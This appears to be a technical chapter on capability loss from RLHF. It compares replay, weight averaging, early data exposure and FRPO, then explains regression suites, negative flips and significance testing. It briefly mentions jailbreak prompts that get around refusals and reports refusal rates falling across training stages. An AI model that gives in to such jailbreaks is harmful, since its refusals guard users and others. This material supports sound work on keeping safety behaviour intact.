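In this form, the term applies only to the preferred responses in the comparison data. It stops the policy from drifting away from answers that people liked, but it doesn't train skills that are missing from the comparisons. A team that wants DPO to preserve translation would have to include translations among the preferred responses or add a separate loss on other text.

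## Where replay falls short, and the alternatives tested against it

Replay means training a model again on old data so that it keeps old abilities, as PPO-ptx does with pretraining text. It can only be relied on to protect abilities that the replayed text exercises. A random sample of web text consists mostly of common kinds of writing, so the model gets little practice at rare skills. If one pretraining token in a million belonged to a Welsh-to-English translation, a random sample of 1.6 billion tokens would contain about 1,600 such tokens, or two to three pages.

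### Replay against weight averaging

Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data is public. They added between 100 million and 1.6 billion tokens of randomly chosen pretraining text to their 400 million tokens of RLHF data. They compared the results with weight averaging, which blends the model's weights from before and after RLHF. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation.

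They suspect poor coverage, since even the largest replay sample was a tiny part of the pretraining data. They put it at about 0.03% of 1.2 trillion tokens, but that is the share for 400 million tokens. The largest sample had 1.6 billion, or 0.13%, which is still small, so the explanation remains plausible. A direct test would be to add more translations to the sample and check whether the translation score recovers.

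This comparison provides only limited evidence about PPO-ptx, because it tested replay during supervised training. The researchers first ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off, saving the best of 32 responses to each prompt along the way. They then went back to the starting model and trained it on the saved responses, with pretraining text mixed in. They could give replay more weight only by adding more text, whereas OpenAI could raise γ without adding any.

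### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging needs no further training. Write θ₀ for the weights of the SFT model, θ for the weights after RLHF, and w for the mixing weight. Each weight in the averaged model is

(1 − w) · θ₀ + w · θ.

Setting w = 0 gives the SFT model, and w = 1 gives the RLHF model. Each value in between gives a model with its own reward and benchmark scores. Plotting benchmark scores against reward for many values of w gives a trade-off curve, and a method is better if its curve shows more retained ability at the same reward.

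Lin and colleagues drew such curves for several methods. The alternatives included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. All of them reduced forgetting but lost some reward, and averaging had a better curve than nearly all the others. It also did better than PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat but lost more reward for each point of ability it preserved. The researchers published the curves without the underlying numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

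Averaging and the KL penalty are closely related in theory. If RLHF changes the weights only slightly, the averaged model's log-probabilities are roughly a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, apart from rescaling. Its policy is then proportional to ρ^(1−w) · π^w, where ρ is the SFT model and π the RLHF model. If π is the optimal policy for some KL coefficient β, this becomes

ρ · exp(w · r/β),

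which is the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/w. In the earlier three-answer example, training at β = 0.25 led the model to give answer C 91% of the time. Averaging with w = 0.25 would bring that down to 21%, the same as training at β = 1. One training run can therefore stand in for a whole sweep of β.

This approximation makes the two methods equivalent, so it can't explain why averaging did better. One possible reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, while averaging moves the model back towards its old behaviour on every prompt.

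Lin and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on simple classifiers that each rely on n weak features. Features sometimes fail, so a classifier with more of them is more accurate. If two classifiers do the same task and share m features, their average is as accurate as one classifier with 2n²/(n + m) features. For example, if each has 20 features and they share 10, the average is as accurate as one classifier with about 27. If the tasks have no categories in common, averaging does not produce this gain.

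The researchers reasoned that different language tasks share the most in a network's early layers, because they all need good representations of words. They averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and kept the RLHF weights in the rest. Both the reward and the benchmark scores improved, and the researchers saw the same pattern with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. These results are better evidence than the classifier theory, which describes something very different from a real language model.

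### Choosing the mixing weight

Lin and colleagues recommend a mixing weight of 0.2 and report that it reduced forgetting without lowering the reward. By their formula, 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made, so an undiminished reward would be surprising. They may have meant 0.2 as the SFT model's share. Before using the number, readers can check which model the weight applies to by confirming that w = 0 reproduces the SFT model's scores.

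Measuring the curve is safer. Steps of 0.1 in the averaging weight give eleven models, including the two originals, and each needs evaluation but no training. As in a sweep of β, the team should judge quality by something other than the reward, because averaging can improve an over-optimised model while lowering its reward.

Merging can have the same coverage problem as replay. Lin and colleagues tried an existing merging method that uses labelled examples from one task to set a separate mixing weight for each layer. When they tuned it on reading comprehension, the merged model did poorly on common-sense questions. A team should therefore keep some benchmarks out of the tuning to check whether other skills survive.

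Their own refinement sets only three mixing weights, one for each third of the layers. It fixes the average of the three, then adjusts them so that the merged model assigns high probability to about 2,000 high-reward responses written by the RLHF model. Using six or nine groups of layers worked slightly less well, probably because of overfitting. They also applied the method, with an average weight of 0.2, to two open chat models with about 7 billion parameters:

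| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading comprehension | Common sense | French-to-English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Same, with averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Same, with averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so these models gained ability without losing quality. But the gains are small, from 0.1 to 1.5 points, and without the scores from before preference training we can't tell how much of the lost ability the models recovered. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so a team with a much larger model should measure its own curve before relying on averaging.

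### How much replay is enough

The most detailed figures on the amount of replay come from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. Pretraining data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mix. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of pretraining text, on average. Across 1,500 runs, they found that this formula fitted well:

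rise in pretraining loss = A · Dᵇ / ((1 + B · p) · N)ᵃ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and larger models reduce it.

In the formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model bigger. B is 544 for scientific papers from arXiv, so with 1% replay a model forgets as if it had 6.4 times as many parameters. For a dataset of mathematics problems, which looks very different from ordinary web text, B is 9,135, so the factor is 92.

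The next table applies the formula to 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the largest amount tested. The values are rises in loss, in nats per token.

| Fine-tuning text | Parameters | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| arXiv papers | 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics problems | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |

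Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. That is a fair summary for the larger model, whose remaining forgetting is mostly the constant E, about 0.06 nats, which replay doesn't affect. But the smallest model still forgets noticeably after training on arXiv papers. Replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text, and when that text was scarce, a little replay helped by slowing overfitting.

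The largest model trained for at most 12,000 steps of about 115,000 tokens each, so replay at 1% of the fine-tuning mix came to no more than 14 million tokens, or 0.014% of the model's pretraining data. Lin and colleagues replayed a share about ten times as large, but their model still did worse at translation than the averaged model.

The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Pretraining loss is an average over all text, so common kinds of writing dominate it. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and training makes the correct token 20 times less likely there, the loss on those tokens rises by 3 nats but the average rises by only 0.0003. The formula's typical error is 0.3% to 0.9% of the loss, or 0.01 to 0.03 nats for a model with a loss of 3, so a change this small would be undetectable. A team can use the 1% figure as a starting point for preserving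 general knowledge of language, but it still needs a separate test for each skill it cares about. The Apple experiments also used ordinary next-token training, and training on a reward might change a model more.

### When the pretraining data is not available

A team without the pretraining data can replay examples chosen for particular skills, which can provide much more practice per token than random text. A thousand translated sentences of 50 tokens each provide 50,000 tokens of translation practice, about 30 times as much as the 1.6-billion-token sample in the Welsh example contains. But someone has to know in advance which skills are at risk.

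Replay text that a model writes itself, which worked as a substitute in next-token training, can also protect what the model learned from reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, using models they had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning such a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakens its refusals. They had the safety-trained model write new answers to 5% of the prompts from its safety training, then added those answers to the mathematics data. The fine-tuned model then kept more of its safety training. This shows that a small sample can protect one narrow behaviour, but covering everything a model learned in pretraining is much harder.

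On-policy distillation repairs a model after it has lost a skill, and it needs no old text. The team collects prompts that call for the skill, and the damaged model answers them. An earlier checkpoint that still has the skill then assigns a probability to each token of those answers. Training lowers KL(policy‖checkpoint), so the model moves towards what the checkpoint would have written. This is the usual KL penalty without a reward, applied to prompts chosen for the lost skill. The choice of prompts matters because the method would also undo RLHF on any prompt where the new behaviour is better.

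Like reinforcement learning, distillation relies on the model's own samples, so it is weak when a skill has almost disappeared. In the table's example, a translation has only two possible words, and the checkpoint gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The table compares how strongly each kind of training raises that word's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. Replay here means training on text sampled from the checkpoint.

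| Damaged model's probability for the right word | Pull from on-policy distillation | Pull from replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

When a skill is half lost, distillation gives a slightly stronger training signal for recovering it than replay does. When the skill is almost gone, replay's signal is about 13 times as strong as distillation's, because replay shows the model the right word whether or not the model would have written it. A team whose model has almost lost a skill could start with a few replayed examples and switch to distillation once the model produces reasonable answers again.

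### Mixing later data into pretraining

Developers can also prepare a model before it loses any capability. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, post-trained each on either music data or instructions, and then fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the post-training data into pretraining. They wanted to know how much of what the models learned in post-training would remain after fine-tuning.

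In one set of runs, they post-trained every model until it stopped improving on the music data. The models then predicted music about equally well, whether or not they had seen any during pretraining. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining kept more of what they had learned. A test run straight after post-training would not have shown this difference.

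Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music example exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving examples into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. They conclude that the best split puts some of the examples in each.

Early exposure also reduced the damage that post-training did to general ability. Among models equally skilled on the post-training data, those with early exposure were better at predicting ordinary web text after all three stages. This benefit matters most for the alignment tax because it concerns abilities the model had before post-training.

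To explain the effect, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two numbers, u and v. Training changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. If both are zero, neither can change, so post-training can't create a feature that pretraining left at zero. The network has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites them. A little exposure to the new skill during pretraining creates features used only for that skill. In the analysis, later data never activates these features, so later training doesn't change them. Real subjects overlap more, so in practice the protection is only partial.

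The researchers also tried adding 1% pretraining text during post-training, following the Apple result. In their 135-million-parameter models, this improved retention beyond what early exposure achieved alone. In their billion-parameter models, replay protected the new skill less but still helped preserve general ability. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also added to the benefit of early exposure in the smaller models.

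All these results are measured in loss rather than benchmark scores, because models this small do little better than chance on many tasks. The fine-tuning was supervised, so it is unknown whether early exposure also protects skills from reinforcement learning. Only developers who control pretraining can use early exposure.

### Training for rewards that survive later fine-tuning

A team without that control can still change its reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF maximises the policy's average reward. Fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), a method from Sabbaghi and colleagues, instead maximises the lowest average reward among all policies Q for which KL(Q‖policy) is below a limit. This is meant to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, which is expected to move it within that limit in an unknown direction.

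The worst such policy has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, which is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed. After some algebra, the objective becomes

−λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)] − β · KL(policy‖reference).

A small λ gives heavy weight to bad responses, while a very large λ gives nearly the ordinary average. For example, suppose policy A always earns a reward of 0.7, while policy B earns 1 in 80% of its responses and 0 in the rest. B's average is 0.8, so it scores higher under ordinary RLHF. At λ = 0.2, the first term is 0.70 for A and 0.32 for B, because a small shift towards B's failures would greatly reduce its average reward. At λ = 2, B's term rises to 0.76, above A's 0.70.

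Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest setting λ to the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2 · KL limit). To find a realistic limit, they fine-tuned models with many different settings. Most models ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from where they started, and helpfulness collapsed in those that went beyond 0.3. The standard deviation of the reward was about 0.07 in safety training, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and about 0.5 in mathematics training, which gives a λ between 0.65 and 2.5.

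They tested the method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on competition problems, then fine-tuned each one on 25,000 coding examples and measured its math and coding skills. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Mathematics (MATH500) before coding stage | Mathematics after | Coding (MBPP+) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
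| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The GRPO model ended well below the 56.6% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored before any of this training. At λ = 2, FRPO kept 22 percentage points more mathematics accuracy than GRPO, with almost the same coding score. The values on either side of 2 also did well, so the gain doesn't come just from picking the luckiest of seven settings. But the uneven results at low λ suggest that the exact numbers are noisy. The researchers used LoRA for the coding stage because fine-tuning all the weights substantially lowered mathematics accuracy, so the table doesn't show how well FRPO preserves accuracy under a heavier update.

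In the safety experiments, models trained with FRPO kept refusing harmful requests more often than GRPO models after fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics. A Mistral model trained with FRPO still learned mathematics about as well as its GRPO counterpart, scoring 56.2% on GSM8K compared with 55.5%. Among safety-trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones tended to lose less for the same amount of drift.

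One result was that, among settings that kept the model helpful, a smaller KL penalty (lower β) during safety training produced refusals that survived later fine-tuning better. The penalty limits how far training can search for a robust policy. A team may therefore have to choose between staying close to the reference model and making new behaviour last.

FRPO protects only the behaviour that its reward measures. It can help preserve the effects of RLHF through a later coding stage, but it doesn't prevent RLHF itself from degrading translation. That requires a method that preserves or restores earlier abilities.

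| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it retained in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random pretraining text | The pretraining data | Training on the extra text | Most of the average pretraining loss, with 1% replay (Bethune and colleagues); more reading comprehension than averaging, but less common sense and translation (Lin and colleagues) |
| Replay of the model's own answers | Prompts for the old behaviour and the model that still shows it | Generating the answers and some extra training | Refusals after fine-tuning on mathematics (Sabbaghi and colleagues) |
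| Weight averaging | The weights from before and after RLHF | Evaluating several mixtures | Small gains on three kinds of benchmark in 7-billion-parameter models (Lin and colleagues) |
| Early data exposure | Control of pretraining, with the later data ready in time | Planning, and possibly a weaker result straight after post-training | Post-training skills and general text prediction after a third stage, in models of up to a billion parameters (Feng and colleagues) |
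| FRPO | Control of the reinforcement learning stage | Choosing λ; no extra computation per step | 64.5% in mathematics after a coding stage, against 42.3% with GRPO (Sabbaghi and colleagues) |

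## Building a regression suite and reading its results

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team runs on each new version of a model, comparing the results with the old version's. It can show which abilities training has damaged and at which stage. Reading the results takes some statistics, because two equally good models can easily differ by a percentage point on a test of 1,000 questions.

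### Choosing what to test

The list of tests should start from what the old model could do and what its users rely on, because the goals of the new training are a poor guide to what may be lost. A team that trains on mathematics and code can already see progress there in its reward curve. It needs separate tests for the other abilities it wants to keep, such as translation, reading comprehension, rare facts and less common languages.

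Rare facts belong in the regression suite because a model's recall of them can get worse while nearly everything else improves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for two generations of open 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. Between OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, scores rose from 49.2% to 96.2% on competition mathematics and from 77.1% to 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, fell from 37.2% to 30.9%. Any part of the training recipe could have caused the drop, since the newer model also had different pretraining data.

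One ability may need several tests. Lai and colleagues found the drop on POPE only when the model reasoned before answering, so reasoning models need tests both with and without reasoning. To detect narrowing, the suite should sample several answers to some of its questions.

The scoring rule can hide a loss too. Many coding tests use pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. If a model's chance of success per attempt falls from 50% to 30%, its chance of at least one success in ten falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%.

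### Fixing prompts, formats and graders

A regression test has to run both versions of the model under identical conditions, because small differences can outweigh the effects of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give several examples in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of open models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In one, models often ignored the required answer format on MATH, a set of competition problems, so code that searched for the answer in three ways instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points.

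The prompt can matter even more. On DeepMind Mathematics, another test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20.0% with a prompt made of solved examples and 39.4% with one that explained the answer format and asked for reasoning. The score of a model trained from the same Llama base with an older Tülu recipe fell from 21.7% to 13.6%. The two models were about equal with the solved examples, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was almost three times as accurate with the other prompt.

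Preference training changes a model's style, which makes such problems more likely. The Tülu 3 models tended to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even on DeepMind Mathematics, where the prompt didn't call for it. This often disrupted their reasoning and also broke the code that extracted their answers. Both effects lower the score, but only the disrupted reasoning is a loss of capability.

A team should freeze the prompts, sampling settings, length limit, answer-extraction code and the version of any model that acts as a judge. If one of these has to change, the team should rerun the old model too. The length limit matters most for models that have learned to write longer answers, because a cut-off answer usually counts as wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) excludes cut-off answers from its comparison of successive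 model releases. Before a release, it is better to count them separately, since users may run into a similar limit.

Keeping test conditions fixed makes results reproducible, even between organisations. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes retesting another team's model with a fixed version of a public test program and reproducing the published MMLU score of 26.9 exactly.

### Keeping some tests unseen

A team that chooses β, γ and its data based on benchmark scores will gradually fit its choices to those benchmarks. To guard against this, Lambert and colleagues split their tests into a development set, which they used to guide decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. The unseen set covered the same skills as the development set, except safety.

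The split showed that one gain in development did not generalize. Adding synthetic SFT examples written for invented personas raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 53.6% to 72.8%. On an unseen test with the same structure but different kinds of instruction, the model scored 18.0% without these examples and 17.6% with them. The model seems to have learned IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction rather than the general skill of following instructions.

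The same thing can happen when a team tunes replay or weight averaging to repair a capability loss. An unseen test stays useful only while nobody acts on its results, so a team that checks one before every release will have to replace it occasionally. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo generation, also calls for developers to declare which tests they kept out of development, so readers know which scores to trust.

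### Comparing each stage with the one before

A team can trace a capability loss to the training stage that caused it by running the suite on the pretrained model, the SFT model and the model from every later stage. Long reinforcement learning runs also need tests at intermediate checkpoints, because some losses appear only late in a run. The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, in percent.

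| Skill | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard (development) | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Reasoning | AGIEval (unseen) | 56.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH (development) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval (development) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Coding | BigCodeBench (unseen) | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
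| Average of five skills | Development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Average of five skills | Unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

Both averages rise at every stage, but coding gets worse on both tests. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improve performance on the harder unseen coding test, which is true of their 70-billion-parameter model (12.2% to 21.6%) but not of this one. But the unseen test has only 148 problems, so this model's fall from 11.5% to 7.4% means it solved 11 problems instead of 17.

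Testing after each stage also catches losses that a later stage repairs. The 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 63.4% on MATH after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a gain and miss the drop. RLVR trained this model on mathematics, so it could make up for the drop, but a skill outside the RLVR data might not have recovered.

Comparing scores after each training stage helps show where to start fixing a regression. On one set of 300 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the smaller model refused 88.3% after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. DPO accounts for 18.6 of the 26.3 percentage points lost, so its data and settings are the first place to look.

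If a team compares each version only with the last, small losses can add up unnoticed. Ten updates that each lower a score by half a point lower it by five points in total, though each drop may look like noise. Every comparison should therefore also include the same early version.

### Negative flips

Models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea from image classification to language tasks.

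Suppose a team gives both versions the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 135 | 200 |
| Total | 805 | 195 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 80.5%, but the new model fails 60 questions that the old model got right. Xie and colleagues divide these negative flips by all questions, for a negative flip rate of 6.0%. Sheng and Lu divide them by the questions the old model got right, for a rate of 7.5%.

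The two rates differ more when the old model is weak. If the old model's accuracy was 20%, a rate of 6% of all items means that the new model fails 30% of the items the old one got right. The rate over all items is easier to relate to accuracy, because the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips. The rate over previously correct items matters more to existing users, because it is the chance that something that used to work will now fail. A published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

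Some flips occur without any deliberate change. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, a second time with a different random seed, 2.3% to 4.2% of items on four tasks flipped from right to wrong, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Replacing BERT with a larger version raised accuracy by 0.35 points on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but 2.8% of the items flipped from right to wrong.

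Flips are harder to define for summaries and other answers that are neither right nor wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) counts any fall in an item's score. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average overlap between the model's summaries and human ones barely changed, from 32.1 to 32.3, yet 49% of the summaries scored lower. Two equally good models could easily give a figure near 50%, so the rate alone means little. *MUSCLE* also reports the average size of the falls, which is more informative.

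They suggest tracking changes between one wrong answer and another as well, because users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes.

### Testing whether a change is real

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two models on the same items. It uses only the items that flipped. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative, so the 125 flips in the example should split about evenly. The test statistic is

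(65 − 60)² / (65 + 60) = 0.2.

Only values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time, so the half-point gain is no evidence of improvement.

This result also doesn't rule out that the model has become worse. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √125/1,000, or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +2.7 points. The new version could therefore be more than 1.5 points less accurate than the old one.

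Tests with few flips need an exact calculation instead. Tülu 3's coding score fell by six problems out of 148. If six problems flipped negatively and none positively, the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models is 2 · (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. If seven flipped negatively and one positively, the chance is 7.0%. We can't tell from the published scores which case applies, so the drop may be due to chance. With five or fewer flips, even a result where every flip is negative isn't significant at the 5% level.

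A team can estimate in advance how many items it needs. To detect a drop of size d with 80% probability, at the 5% level, the number is about

n = 7.85 · f / d²,

where f is the share of items that flip in either direction. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. In the example, f is 0.125.

| True drop in accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 |
| 3 points | 1,090 |
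| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. Giving each model a separate set would take far more, over 25,000 questions per model for a one-point drop. A shared set can be smaller when the versions are more alike. If only 4% of answers flip between right and wrong, about 3,100 questions are enough to detect the same drop.

Few benchmarks are large enough to detect a one-point drop. GSM8K has 1,319 problems and HumanEval, a coding test, has 164. Pooling tests of the same skill helps, and Ettinger and colleagues do this when they test base models. They also add examples to noisy tasks or remove those tasks. Removing a noisy task prevents false alarms but can leave an ability untested.

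### Setting thresholds and repeating runs

A suite with many tests will often raise false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model whose abilities haven't changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these false positives will be apparent gains, but the chance of at least one apparent loss is still 40%.

A simple rule such as "no test may drop by a full point" raises far more false alarms. On a 1,000-item test like the one in the example, a new version that is just as good will score at least one point lower nearly one time in five. With 20 such tests, at least one drop of that size is almost certain, so the team would soon learn to ignore the rule.

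The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a one-point drop then takes about 18,700 items instead of 9,800.

An option that takes fewer resources is to keep the 5% level for the first test and repeat any test that shows a significant drop, using fresh items. An unchanged model has a 2.5% chance of a significant drop each time, so it fails both tests 0.06% of the time. Over 20 abilities, the chance of any confirmed false alarm is about 1.2%. But if each test detects a real loss 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The follow-up test should therefore be larger than the first.

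Running the same items again also shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model always gives the same result on 900 questions and has an even chance of being right on the other 100. Two runs of this model will disagree on about 50 questions, and about 25 of those will look like negative flips. If an update then produces 60 negative flips, a large share of them may be due to chance.

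Averaging several runs reduces this variation. In the example, the difference in accuracy on the 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between two single runs, and about 0.35 points between two averages of four runs. More runs don't make up for too few questions, because a small set may still represent the skill badly. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 method by Cacioli that samples each item repeatedly and tests whether the model's behaviour on that item has reliably changed.

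These calculations suggest a procedure for each ability:

1. Before seeing any results, decide how large a loss is acceptable, and use the formula to choose the number of items.
2. Run the old version at least twice to find out how many flips occur by chance.
3. Run the new version on the same items and calculate the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy.
4. Pass the new version if the whole interval lies above the largest acceptable loss. Investigate if the whole interval lies below zero, even when the loss may be small enough to accept. In other cases, test more items.

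The interval in the example starts at −1.7 points, so the new version passes if the team accepts a loss of up to two points. If the limit is one point, the result is inconclusive.

Averages are the wrong standard for a few items. For example, if the model must always give the correct emergency number, a single failure is reason enough to stop. Such items belong in a separate list where a person reviews every negative flip.

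### Training methods that reduce flips

Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for developers who add an adapter, a small set of task-specific weights, to a base model. When the base model changes, they have to train a new adapter, and some items flip. MUSCLE trains the new adapter further, using the old and new models as teachers. The adapter learns to match the new model's probabilities where it predicts the next token correctly, and the old model's where it predicts wrongly.

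On HellaSwag, MUSCLE cut negative flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1% of items. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%. If negative flips had kept the same share of all errors, they would have fallen to 7.8%, so more than half of the reduction may reflect better accuracy. MUSCLE helped less, or not at all, when the new base model was much better than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag rose from 3.1% to 3.3%. The experiments covered updates to base models, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

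*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses preference training directly. It defines a negative flip as a case where a reward model or judge model ranks the SFT model's response above the trained model's. During PPO, FlipGuard adds a loss term that makes the SFT model's response more likely, but only on prompts where that response scores higher than the policy's by more than a small margin.

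With DPO, the extra term applies only while the preferred response is less likely than it was under the SFT model. It resembles the likelihood term that some developers add to DPO, but that term has no such cutoff.

According to a Llama 3 70B judge, a Mistral model trained with PPO on general preference data answered 25.8% of prompts worse than its SFT version did. FlipGuard lowered this to 22.5%. In DPO training on a Chinese dataset about values and safety, it lowered the rate from 53.2% to 31.3%. In PPO, whether FlipGuard's extra term applies depends on a reward model's scores, so FlipGuard can't correct answers that this model overrates and offers little protection against over-optimisation.

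Weight averaging can also reduce negative flips. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the old version of a text classifier on old and new data together, then averaged the old and new weights. This cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new version's higher accuracy. Their classifiers were small and sorted text into at most 77 categories. A team that averages a large model's weights from before and after RLHF could still count flips at each mixing weight, since it has to run the tests anyway.

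### Predicting which items will regress

A team could send some requests to the old version of a model if it could tell which ones the new version was likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on six benchmarks and five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The signs included the new model's confidence in its answer, the KL divergence between the two versions, and how much more likely the answer was under the new model than the old one. None worked best for every task or every update.

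Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. When negative flips on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were randomly paired with items that stayed correct, the flip had lower confidence in 82% to 85% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%. But this comparison included only items that the old model had got right, which a deployed system can't identify. Across all items, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because low confidence also marks many questions that both versions get wrong.

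On harder mathematics and on code, comparing the versions' probabilities added useful information more often. The evidence on code is limited because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets on average, but that doesn't mean it can identify which individual items will fail.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This repairs some negative flips, but it also discards correct answers from the new model. Only one of the examples they discuss, the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval, had a clear net gain. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, about three of 164 problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. For now, such signals can't replace testing.

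### What average scores hide

Zhu and colleagues tested their Mistral models on six benchmarks, and the averages hid large losses in mathematics on one of them, GSM8K:

| Model | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.9 | 60.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 60.7 |
| PPO with FlipGuard | 39.0 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 5.5 | 58.6 |
| DPO with FlipGuard | 24.7 | 63.2 |

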